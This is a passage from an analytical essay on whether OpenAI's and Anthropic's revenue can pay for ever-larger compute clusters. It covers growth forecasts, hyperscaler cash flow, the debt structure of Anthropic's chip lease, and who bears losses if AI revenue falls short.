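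Both developers have recently grown faster than any of these rates. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August, as You and Bye report. It is less clear whether growth can stay high enough for four years, since growing 2.1 times a year from mid-August 2026 to mid-2030 multiplies revenue by more than 18.

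### How Epoch AI's forecast has done so far

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast assumed that revenue would keep tripling each year. That growth would have taken the two developers' combined run rate from $6.5 billion at the beginning of 2025 to about $39 billion by mid-August 2026. Doubling each year, the low end of the range in Epoch AI's chapter on investment, would have taken it to $20 billion. The actual figure was about $105 billion, which the tripling trend would not have reached until July 2027.

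Almost nine tenths of the excess over the threefold trend came from Anthropic, whose run rate went from $1 billion to $65 billion in 19 months. OpenAI, which dominated the market when Epoch AI made its forecast, was only slightly ahead of the trend. The forecast was far too low for Anthropic, which then overtook OpenAI.

OpenAI has projected slower growth than it achieved in the past. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) reports that the company projected revenue of $12.7 billion for 2025 and $100 billion or $125 billion for 2029. Heninger estimated that this meant growth of about 1.5 times a year, and that OpenAI's past growth of 3.2 times a year would have brought revenue to $1.4 trillion in 2029. OpenAI's revenue is on course to grow about 2.7 times in 2026, which is much closer to the past rate than to the projected one.

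The early surplus has made the later targets easier to reach. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic needed to multiply their revenue by 2.8 each year to reach $2 trillion by mid-2030. They now need to multiply it by 2.1 each year. The yearly multiple needed to reach $650 billion has fallen from 2.3 to 1.6.

### If growth slows each year

Fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get larger. You and Bye describe a typical path for AI developers, in which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. The second row below follows that path from August 2026. In the others, the slowdown starts a year later, a year earlier or two years earlier. The last step in each row covers only ten and a half months, to mid-2030.

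| Growth in successive years | Anthropic, mid-2030 | OpenAI, mid-2030 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 1.5 times | $1.7 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 times | $742 billion | $438 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.25 times | $309 billion | $182 billion | $491 billion |
| 1.5, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 times | $193 billion | $114 billion | $307 billion |

On You and Bye's path, each developer could afford its own $200 billion cluster, and OpenAI would comfortably beat its forecast of $280 billion. The developers' combined revenue would pass JPMorgan's $650 billion in the second half of 2028. It would also reach the nearly $1.1 trillion that JPMorgan's investment requires if chips last five years, but it would fall $800 billion short of Bain's $2 trillion, so other companies would have to supply the rest.

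If growth has already fallen to twofold, Anthropic could still afford the cluster in the base case, but OpenAI would be $16 billion short, and together they would not reach $650 billion. If growth is only 50% in the first year, neither developer would reach $198 billion, although Anthropic would come within $5 billion.

The latest figures are closest to this last path. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 4% a month in late summer, and OpenAI's run rate has been flat since September. If both trends continued, the combined run rate would be about $158 billion in August 2027, around 1.5 times its level a year earlier.

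A few months of slower growth are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, however. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might have started to slow, because its revenue had grown at a rate of sevenfold a year since July 2025, down from tenfold. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue run rate in a single quarter.

### Revenue has to keep up with costs

Revenue of $198 billion in 2030 pays for that year's leading cluster, but not for a more expensive one in 2031. The hardware cost of the leading cluster has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year. If that continued, the 2031 cluster would cost $380 billion and, under the same assumptions, require $376 billion in revenue. A developer that had reached $198 billion by growing by a factor of 1.5 a year would have only $297 billion in 2031 if it kept growing at that rate. The low growth rates needed for the base case are therefore enough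 only if clusters stop getting more expensive. Otherwise, revenue eventually has to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year too.

A developer can pass the target and still lose money. In the third quarter of 2026, compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue and other costs 45%. Suppose that over the next year its revenue triples to $204 billion, its compute bill quadruples, as it has in a typical year, and its other costs double. Compute would then take 77% of revenue and other costs 30%, so Anthropic would have an operating loss of about $15 billion despite passing the $198 billion target.

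For a developer that is losing money, the time to break even depends on how much faster revenue grows than costs. If revenue grows by a factor of g a year and costs by a factor of h:

Years to break even = ln(costs ÷ revenue) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

OpenAI's third-quarter costs, including stock-based pay, were $23.5 billion, which was 2.35 times its revenue. If revenue doubled each year and costs grew by 50% a year, the company would break even in about three years. If costs also doubled each year, it would never break even, and its loss would double each year.

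OpenAI will break even on its forecast 2030 revenue of $280 billion only if its total costs grow by no more than about a third a year, but its compute plan implies growth of 45% a year.

Across the industry, revenue has been growing faster than spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper that puts the capital expenditure of the five largest hyperscalers at $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales were about 5% of that expenditure in 2025 and will be about 11% in 2026. On the paper's figures, spending in 2027 will be 1.4 times its 2026 level, so the ratio will keep rising if the two developers' sales grow faster than that. The ratio is still very low, even allowing for the hyperscalers' use of this equipment for other customers and their own products.

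### Whether past growth is a guide

It is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. To reach $198 billion, Anthropic would need to grow only slightly faster than a mature technology company. Reaching $650 billion would require growth of 1.6 times a year, which is fast but well below doubling. To reach $2 trillion by themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to more than double their revenue every year, starting from over $100 billion.

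This precedent has been a poor guide to AI developers' growth so far. Exponential View, quoted by You and Bye, observes that growth at traditional software companies spikes, then levels off within a year or two of finding a product that customers want. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing by more than 100% a year with revenues well into the billions. Forecasts of their revenue based on the history of software companies would have been too low in each of the past three years.

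Size could still slow the two companies down, because each doubling requires more new sales than the last. To triple within a year from $108 billion, they would have to add $216 billion, twice what they have built up since they began.

You and Bye explain the growth to date as a series of *S-curves*. Sales of a new product typically start slowly, rise quickly, and level off once most potential customers have it. A company can keep growing quickly if a new curve begins before the last one flattens. ChatGPT started one curve, and coding agents started another around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The next might come from agents that can manage large projects or do office work far beyond programming.

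For growth to continue at the same rate, each new product has to add much more revenue than the one before. The combined run rate rose by about $75 billion between the start of 2026 and August, and coding agents were a major cause. A product that tripled revenue again would have to add nearly three times as much. Such a product is possible because office work is a far larger market than programming, but its size and timing are hard to predict from the success of coding agents.

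Revenue could also grow without better models, because many potential customers have yet to adopt the current ones. If combined revenue passes $300 billion in the year to August 2027, You and Bye think AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities stop improving at that point. But growth from adoption alone tends to slow after a few years, and the industry may reach that size too late to cover equipment that developers have to pay for by the early 2030s.

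### How much customers could afford

The targets can also be checked against what customers earn. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, and Heninger puts world output at $111 trillion. The table also uses an assumed round number of one billion *knowledge workers*, people who work mainly with information.

| AI revenue per year | Per knowledge worker | Share of world pay | Share of world output |
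|---|---|---|---|
| $108 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic now) | $108 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $198 billion | $198 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $650 billion | $650 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| $2 trillion | $2,000 | 4% | 1.8% |
| $6 trillion | $6,000 | 12% | 5.4% |

One developer's $198 billion is small by any of these measures. An employer paying a worker $50,000 a year would recover $650 if AI made that worker 1.3% more productive. The $2 trillion target is harder to reach, particularly because many knowledge workers live in countries with low wages. If all the revenue came from employers of the 200 million best-paid knowledge workers, those employers would have to spend $10,000 per worker.

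Customers also have to gain more from AI than they pay for it, or they have no reason to buy it. If developers and other sellers collected a quarter of the value AI created, $2 trillion of revenue would require $8 trillion of value, equal to 16% of world pay. Revenue of $6 trillion would require $24 trillion of value, or nearly half of world pay.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller gains, with AI raising US output by less than 2% over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. A 2% gain for the whole world would be worth about $2.2 trillion a year. Revenue of $198 billion would take 9% of that, $650 billion would take 29%, and $2 trillion would take 90%, leaving customers with little of the gain. If he is right, a few developers could still afford very large clusters, but the industry-wide targets would be mostly out of reach. However, AI can also take revenue from existing products,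 such as search advertising and older software, without increasing total output.

Acemoglu's case depends on how much work AI can do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of copywriters, whose work AI can largely automate but who make up only about 0.17% of the US workforce. Health care workers make up 13%, and Acemoglu thinks their jobs, like those of teachers and skilled tradespeople, are hard to automate because they depend on context and social relationships and have no clear measure of success. On that view, much of the $50 trillion paid to workers worldwide is irrelevant to developers' revenue.

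The potential revenue from consumers is smaller than from employers. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year. OpenAI would need nearly 1.2 billion subscribers at that price to reach $280 billion, so most of the growth in its forecast has to come from businesses, advertising or much more expensive subscriptions.

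### The case for investing far more

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers. Near the optimistic end is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the world economy that Erdil and colleagues (2025) developed at Epoch AI. It suggests that current investment in AI is far too low. The model works as a loop:

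1. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient.
2. Some of the resulting compute goes to training. Above a starting level, each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do an equal additional share of the economy's tasks, until it can do all of them.
3. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" that perform those tasks, adding to what people and machines produce.
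4. Part of the extra output goes back into chips and research.

The *GATE* model sets investment at the level a single *social planner* would choose if they controlled the economy and wanted to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. On the default settings, the planner immediately devotes about a fifth of world output to AI, according to Epoch AI's announcement of the model (2025). Potlogea and Ho put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 66 times what the five largest hyperscalers spent that year.

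The planner is willing to spend so heavily for years before AI produces much because full automation would be extremely valuable. Potlogea and Ho argue that AI would capture much of the $50 trillion a year now paid to workers. If it captured the full amount, a $25 trillion investment would pay for itself by bringing full automation forward by six months.

Potlogea and Ho also tested whether more realistic assumptions would remove the gap between the model and actual investment. Allowing for research benefits that go to competitors and the wider economy barely changed the model's initial investment. They also added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, these changes reduced the model's investment from 24% of world output to 15%, still many times the actual level. They see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't fully explain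 the gap and accept that investors may know something the model leaves out.

The model's assumptions are probably part of the explanation. It assumes that AI can eventually do every task and can replace people in physical work without robots. It also leaves out shortages of training data and laws that reserve some work for people. By default, it predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. However, the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which lowers its predicted growth. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about the cost of expanding quickly controversial, but considered the model a valuable starting point for debate.

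Even if GATE's estimate of AI's value is right, it doesn't show that developers will earn enough revenue. GATE's planner counts every benefit to society, while a developer earns only what customers pay. The model has no prices or competing companies, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the $50 trillion would go to developers. If competition kept prices close to the cost of inference, an enormous investment could ruin the companies that made it even if it benefited the world.

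The paper in Windfall Trust's brief models an economy in which companies invest in data centres because they expect AI to cause sudden jumps in productivity, with up to two such booms in 2029 and 2030. In the model, average economic growth rises from 2% to 7%. This is far less than GATE predicts but still very high for a rich country, so even the spending now planned seems to depend on AI greatly changing the economy.

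### The case for slow adoption

Revenue from AI depends on whether organisations are ready to use it, as well as on what the models can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. The paper expects those capabilities to keep improving quickly and regards AI as transformative. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

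*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags behind invention by decades. The GATE model leaves out this delay. It treats a task as automated if AI could do it, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model has no explicit account of how technology spreads.

In 2026, customers more than tripled their spending with AI developers in under eight months. This may not be strong evidence against slow adoption elsewhere, because programming is unusually easy to automate quickly. A programmer can start using an agent without waiting for a regulator, and can often check its work by running the code. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, coding agents are a poor guide to how quickly law firms, hospitals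 and government offices will adopt AI.

Slow adoption threatens the larger revenue targets much more than the smaller ones. A developer could earn $198 billion from customers who already use AI heavily, without any large change in how hospitals or courts work. To earn $2 trillion by 2030, the industry would probably need large sales in slower-moving fields too. Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect delays in those fields but no figures for how long the delays will last, so we can't tell from their argument whether growth will be closer to 1.5 or 2 times a year.

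The most recent evidence on customers' spending comes from OpenAI. In October 2026 it expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by year-end, Huxiu reports, but spending by both consumers and businesses has since grown less than it expected. Landymore reports that people inside OpenAI blame the flat revenue on customers not spending more.

This could mean that customers have reached the limit of their budgets, but they may simply have disliked OpenAI's latest model. Huxiu puts GPT-6.2's share of spending through *APIs*, which let other companies' software use a model for a fee, at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Customers also have more alternatives. Forlini reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December to a good reception.

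Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help show whether slow growth is due to customers' budgets or to the model. If Anthropic's growth picks up while OpenAI's revenue stays flat, customers are probably switching. If growth stays slow at both companies, the limit is more likely to be what customers are willing to spend.

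## Paying for equipment before the revenue arrives

By the time growth slows, as it did in autumn 2026, a developer has already signed for the compute it expected to need. Amodei's warning to Patel that this can bankrupt a company is mostly about timing. He was confident that AI would soon match what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but less sure how soon trillions of dollars of revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years and could not rule out five. A developer that bought compute for a breakthrough in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the breakthrough came in mid-2028.

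Long contracts make the mistake larger. In Amodei's example, a developer that wants $1 trillion of compute a year has to commit to paying for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

### When growth falls short

Suppose a developer has $60 billion of annual revenue and expects it to triple to $180 billion next year. It commits $90 billion to compute, half of the revenue it expects, and has $40 billion of other costs. If the forecast is right, it makes a profit of $50 billion. If revenue grows only 50%, to $90 billion, the developer spends all of it on compute and loses $40 billion.

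Compute takes all the revenue when:

Actual growth factor = expected growth factor × share of expected revenue committed to compute

A developer that expected threefold growth and committed half of its expected revenue would have nothing left if revenue grew only 1.5-fold (3 × ½ = 1.5). One that expected tenfold growth and committed the same share would have nothing left at fivefold growth. Amodei's $1 trillion example is harsher because the developer commits all of its expected revenue and cannot absorb any shortfall.

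A delay in revenue can bankrupt a developer even if the revenue eventually comes. If revenue stays at $60 billion for a year and then triples, the developer loses $70 billion in the first year and makes $50 billion in the second. It reaches the second year only if it can cover the first year's loss.

OpenAI is already in a similar position. Its annualized revenue in November was well below its forecast and roughly equal to its planned compute spending for the year.

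A developer faces less danger if it can cancel some of its contracts early. If it can cancel 30% of its $90 billion of contracts on 90 days' notice, and gives notice at the start of the year, it saves about $20 billion. That halves its loss when revenue grows 1.5 times. The supplier then has to find another customer, probably when other developers are also cutting back.

Amodei chose to buy enough compute for strong growth but not for another tenfold increase. He argued that Anthropic had more room for error than its rivals because it had better margins and its business customers were less fickle than consumers. But many of those customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, which weakens the point about customers.

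### The cost of buying too little

Patel objected that anyone who expected such powerful AI within three years should buy far more compute, especially if a competitor was doing so. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. The same invented developer shows what each choice risks. If it commits only $45 billion, it can serve no more than $90 billion of revenue:

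| Compute commitment | Result if demand triples | Result if demand grows 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | +$50 billion | −$40 billion |
| $45 billion | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |

The larger commitment earns more on average if the chance of tripling is above 50%. A developer that could not survive a $40 billion loss should want a higher chance, while one that expects to lose its customers permanently to a rival might accept a lower one.

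Anthropic bought too little compute and ran short in the spring of 2026, although that was its one profitable quarter. It then relieved the shortage with expensive short-term compute, which helped turn the profit into a small loss.

Being able to add compute later makes a smaller initial commitment more attractive. If the hypothetical developer could rent the missing $45 billion of compute at a 30% premium, it would still make $36.5 billion when demand tripled. The larger commitment would then be better only if the chance of tripling were above 77%. But extra capacity is not always available later, as customers found in the spring of 2026.

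### Cash and share sales

Developers can cover little of the cost from their own cash. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. OpenAI is still making large losses.

Selling shares suits an uncertain business best, because the company never has to repay the money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It had already raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic Secures $36B Debt to Lease Google’s TPUs, Broadcom Backstops Payments*. Early in the year, Ghaffary reported that OpenAI's funding round was likely to exceed $100 billion.

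An $81 billion share sale would cover one year of delay for the hypothetical developer, but not two. Raising money this way also means giving up more of the company when investors' expectations are lower. Anthropic gave up less than 7% of the company to raise $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. At a third of that valuation, it would have given up about 20%. A developer is most likely to need more money after disappointing revenue, when its shares are worth less.

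### Whether hyperscalers have outspent their cash

Hyperscalers own much of the equipment. Their *free cash flow* is their *operating cash flow*, the cash a business generates before it invests, minus capital expenditure. If the trends that Epoch AI extrapolated in June continue, the five largest hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

The projection was right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year, while their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. Their free cash flow fell from $143.5 billion a year earlier to negative $14 billion. Capital expenditure had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

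Quarterly results for four of the companies come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | When Epoch AI's trend reached zero | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past it | n/a |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

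The four had a combined deficit of about $26 billion in the quarter, more than the five companies' deficit for all nine months. Unless Oracle had a large surplus that quarter, the five together were still generating spare cash in the first half, so they went into deficit in the quarter that Epoch AI projected. Alphabet and Meta went into deficit earlier than their own trends implied.

Cash flow grew 29% over the nine months (李, 2026, *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*), faster than the 23% trend. But capital expenditure doubled, compared with trend growth of 70%.

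One quarter can exaggerate the problem. Alphabet's deficit included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building up a stock of chips to sell. But Microsoft's surplus was larger because some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies excluding Oracle planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year and had spent more than $515 billion by September. That leaves at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter, not much more than the $210 billion spent in the third. Amazon also collects much of its cash late in the year, so the deficit could narrow before it widens again in 2027. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P, which includes SpaceX among the hyperscalers, does not expect their combined cash flow to recover until 2029.

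To help pay for the buildout, the five companies cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, Ehsan reports. They still paid $37 billion in dividends, so about $65 billion in all had to come from savings, borrowing or new shares. Alphabet had raised $85 billion from share sales by the summer, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. In October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US dollar bonds since 2017.

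A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative, and all five companies were profitable when Epoch AI made its projection. Their cloud businesses are also growing quickly, with third-quarter revenue up 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google. But part of that revenue comes from AI developers spending money raised from investors.

### How the Anthropic chip deal works

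Developers with short financial records can borrow heavily if a financially stronger party shares the risk. In the $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's Google-designed chips, a separate company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money and leases out the equipment. According to Epoch AI, the lenders have a claim on more than a gigawatt of chips if Anthropic stops paying.

Keeping the chips, the lease and the debt in one company makes it clear what each lender can claim. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. They divided the debt into three classes:

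| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The A lenders have first claim on any money from selling the chips. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while it owed the full $34.5 billion. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the A lenders would recover their $30 billion and the B lenders would get the remaining $2 billion. If the chips sold for $17 billion, Broadcom would pay the A lenders the missing $13 billion and the B lenders would lose everything. If the chips were worthless, Broadcom would pay its reported maximum of $29 billion and the A lenders would lose $1 billion.

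The real exposure should be smaller, because the lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and Anthropic repays it over time. Quartz (2026) reports that the separate company paid for the chips partly with shareholders' money, and shareholders would normally take losses before lenders.

Broadcom's guarantee makes the loans cheaper. It saves at most $660 million a year in interest on the A2 loans, which is the upper estimate of how much more they would cost at the B rate. Part of that difference arises because A2 lenders accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before the B lenders. At an average rate of about 6%, five equal yearly payments would be $8.2 billion each. At the 10% return used for the 2030 cluster, they would be $9.1 billion each, so the cheaper debt reduces the revenue required for the equipment by about a tenth.

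The data centres are financed in a similar way. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this support, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks the rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Fluidstack's first lease there lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's chip lease, so the building will probably need new chips, and new finance for them, halfway through.

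### Whether finance could become the limit

Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic announced the building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders still provided nearly $50 billion. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic's revenue has since grown severalfold, which should allow it to borrow more.

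The conclusion is reasonable for the near term, but it depends heavily on suppliers' willingness to share the risk. The companies behind the chip deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price and with the same guarantee, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt and expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion of losses. Repayments would reduce the exposure at any one time, but the industry would probably still need more guarantors, or lenders willing to lend without a guarantee.

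Investors became more nervous after Epoch AI published its analysis in August. In October, Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported good results but raised the lower end of its spending plans (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026). A week later, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in a day, their largest fall since the company went public. In one week of November, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

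Anthropic completed its $81 billion share sale that week. At about the same time, SpaceX borrowed $32 billion to get access to chips (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Epoch AI's conclusion has therefore held up in its first serious test, at least for the best-known companies.

Weaker borrowers face much worse terms. Faisal reports that some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. Some private lenders have become more selective, and Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to pass some of their AI loans on to others.

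A rate of 18% would raise the yearly charge for the $200 billion cluster from $53 billion to $64 billion, and the revenue required in the base case from $198 billion to $240 billion. Cutting the chips' life from five years to three would cause a larger increase. High interest rates are therefore less dangerous to a developer than being refused loans altogether, which could leave it unable to pay for equipment it has already ordered.

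The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one market has become more likely to spread to others. It found that such spillovers have been limited so far.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, a total that also includes SpaceX. Paying that amount would take about five and a half years of the five largest companies' operating cash flow at the 2026 rate. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. It is not a forecast of losses, and a company pays out on a guarantee only if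 another company fails to pay.

The Bank's warning is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, because money can be plentiful now and still disappear quickly if expectations of AI revenue fall. The Bank also thinks that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, their building programme could make borrowing more expensive for them even before lenders refuse to lend.

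### Suppliers that fund their customers

A chip company has a strong reason to help its customers borrow. Suppose it lends a developer $10 billion to buy chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's. It reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. If the developer repays nothing, the chip company writes off the $10 billion loan but has spent only $2.5 billion in cash, so it can take lending risks that would deter a bank.

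A guarantee requires even less money upfront. Broadcom supplies none of the $30 billion it backs, yet the deal immediately brings it sales. Faisal reports that the Bank of England pointed to Nvidia's support for companies across the AI industry, which has led to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia".

This kind of finance can be sensible because a supplier may know better than a bank what its equipment is worth and who else could use it. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease instead of selling the chips in a hurry. Supplier finance does not change how much customers pay for AI, which is the revenue that has to justify the equipment.

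Supplier guarantees make chip sales a less reliable sign of demand and concentrate several risks in the same company. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and guarantees the rent on its data centres. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a major customer and the value of its stake, and might also have to pay the guarantee. Broadcom would similarly have to pay lenders when its own sales were falling. In an industry-wide slump, lenders would be more likely to need these guarantees and suppliers would be less able to pay them.

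### Who loses if revenue falls short

A developer short of revenue would first cut research and cancel whatever computing contracts it could. The owners of that computing capacity would lose rent even if the developer survived. If the developer still could not pay its debts, its shareholders would lose most or all of their money, including anyone who bought at a high valuation in the latest share sale.

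If the developer stops paying, the lenders' loss depends on what the chips are worth at that point. Suppose a separate company owns the $200 billion cluster, has borrowed the full price and has divided the debt in the same proportions as the Anthropic deal. If the developer stops paying after two years, the owner still owes $131 billion, assuming equal yearly payments at 10% interest. If the chips have lost 28% of their value each year, they are worth $104 billion, which is less than the debt.

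In a slump, other companies would be selling chips too, which could push prices down. If the chips in this sale fetched half their expected value, they would raise $52 billion. The guarantor would have to pay $62 billion, and the lenders without a guarantee would lose $17 billion.

Hyperscalers could usually cover such losses with profits from their other businesses, but companies that do little except rent out AI chips could not. Hyperscalers would still own the data centres, but their profits would fall because depreciation continues whether or not anyone rents the machines. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has yet to book, but those contracts are worth only as much as the customers can pay. A slump would quickly reduce chip makers' sales, which depend on demand for new equipment, while data centre owners could continue to rent out what they have.

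Some of the loss could reach people with no direct connection to AI. The Bank of England warns that in a severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds. Governments would then pay more to borrow.

A new owner that paid $52 billion for the cluster and used it for its remaining three years would need only $21 billion a year to earn a 10% return, compared with the original $53 billion. It could therefore offer AI at much lower prices. Customers would gain, but surviving developers that had paid full price for their equipment would find it harder to recover their costs, even if they had forecast their own demand correctly.

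### Why available finance is weak evidence

Lenders can be right to finance a project that never earns an adequate return if they can expect to be repaid anyway. Broadcom guarantees about 87% of the money in the Anthropic chip deal, so most of the lenders needed to believe only that Anthropic or Broadcom would repay them.

The B lenders' interest rate is better evidence about Anthropic itself. It is 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders' rate. If a default would cost the B lenders everything and the A2 lenders nothing, the extra interest compensates for a 2.5% chance of default each year, or about 12% over five years. This suggests the B lenders expected Anthropic to keep paying its rent.

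But Anthropic could pay that rent for years from the $81 billion it raised from shareholders, even if the chips earned too little to cover their cost. Epoch AI expects a record of regular payments to make later deals larger and cheaper. That record would reassure lenders whether or not the chips were profitable, so they could finance many more clusters before anyone knew whether the first ones had earned back their cost.

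Shareholders depend more directly on future profits, but they may invest without expecting success. A share with a one-in-five chance of rising to ten times its price is worth twice that price on average, even if it otherwise becomes worthless. An investor with a diversified portfolio could reasonably buy shares in a developer on those odds while believing that its revenue would probably never justify its spending.
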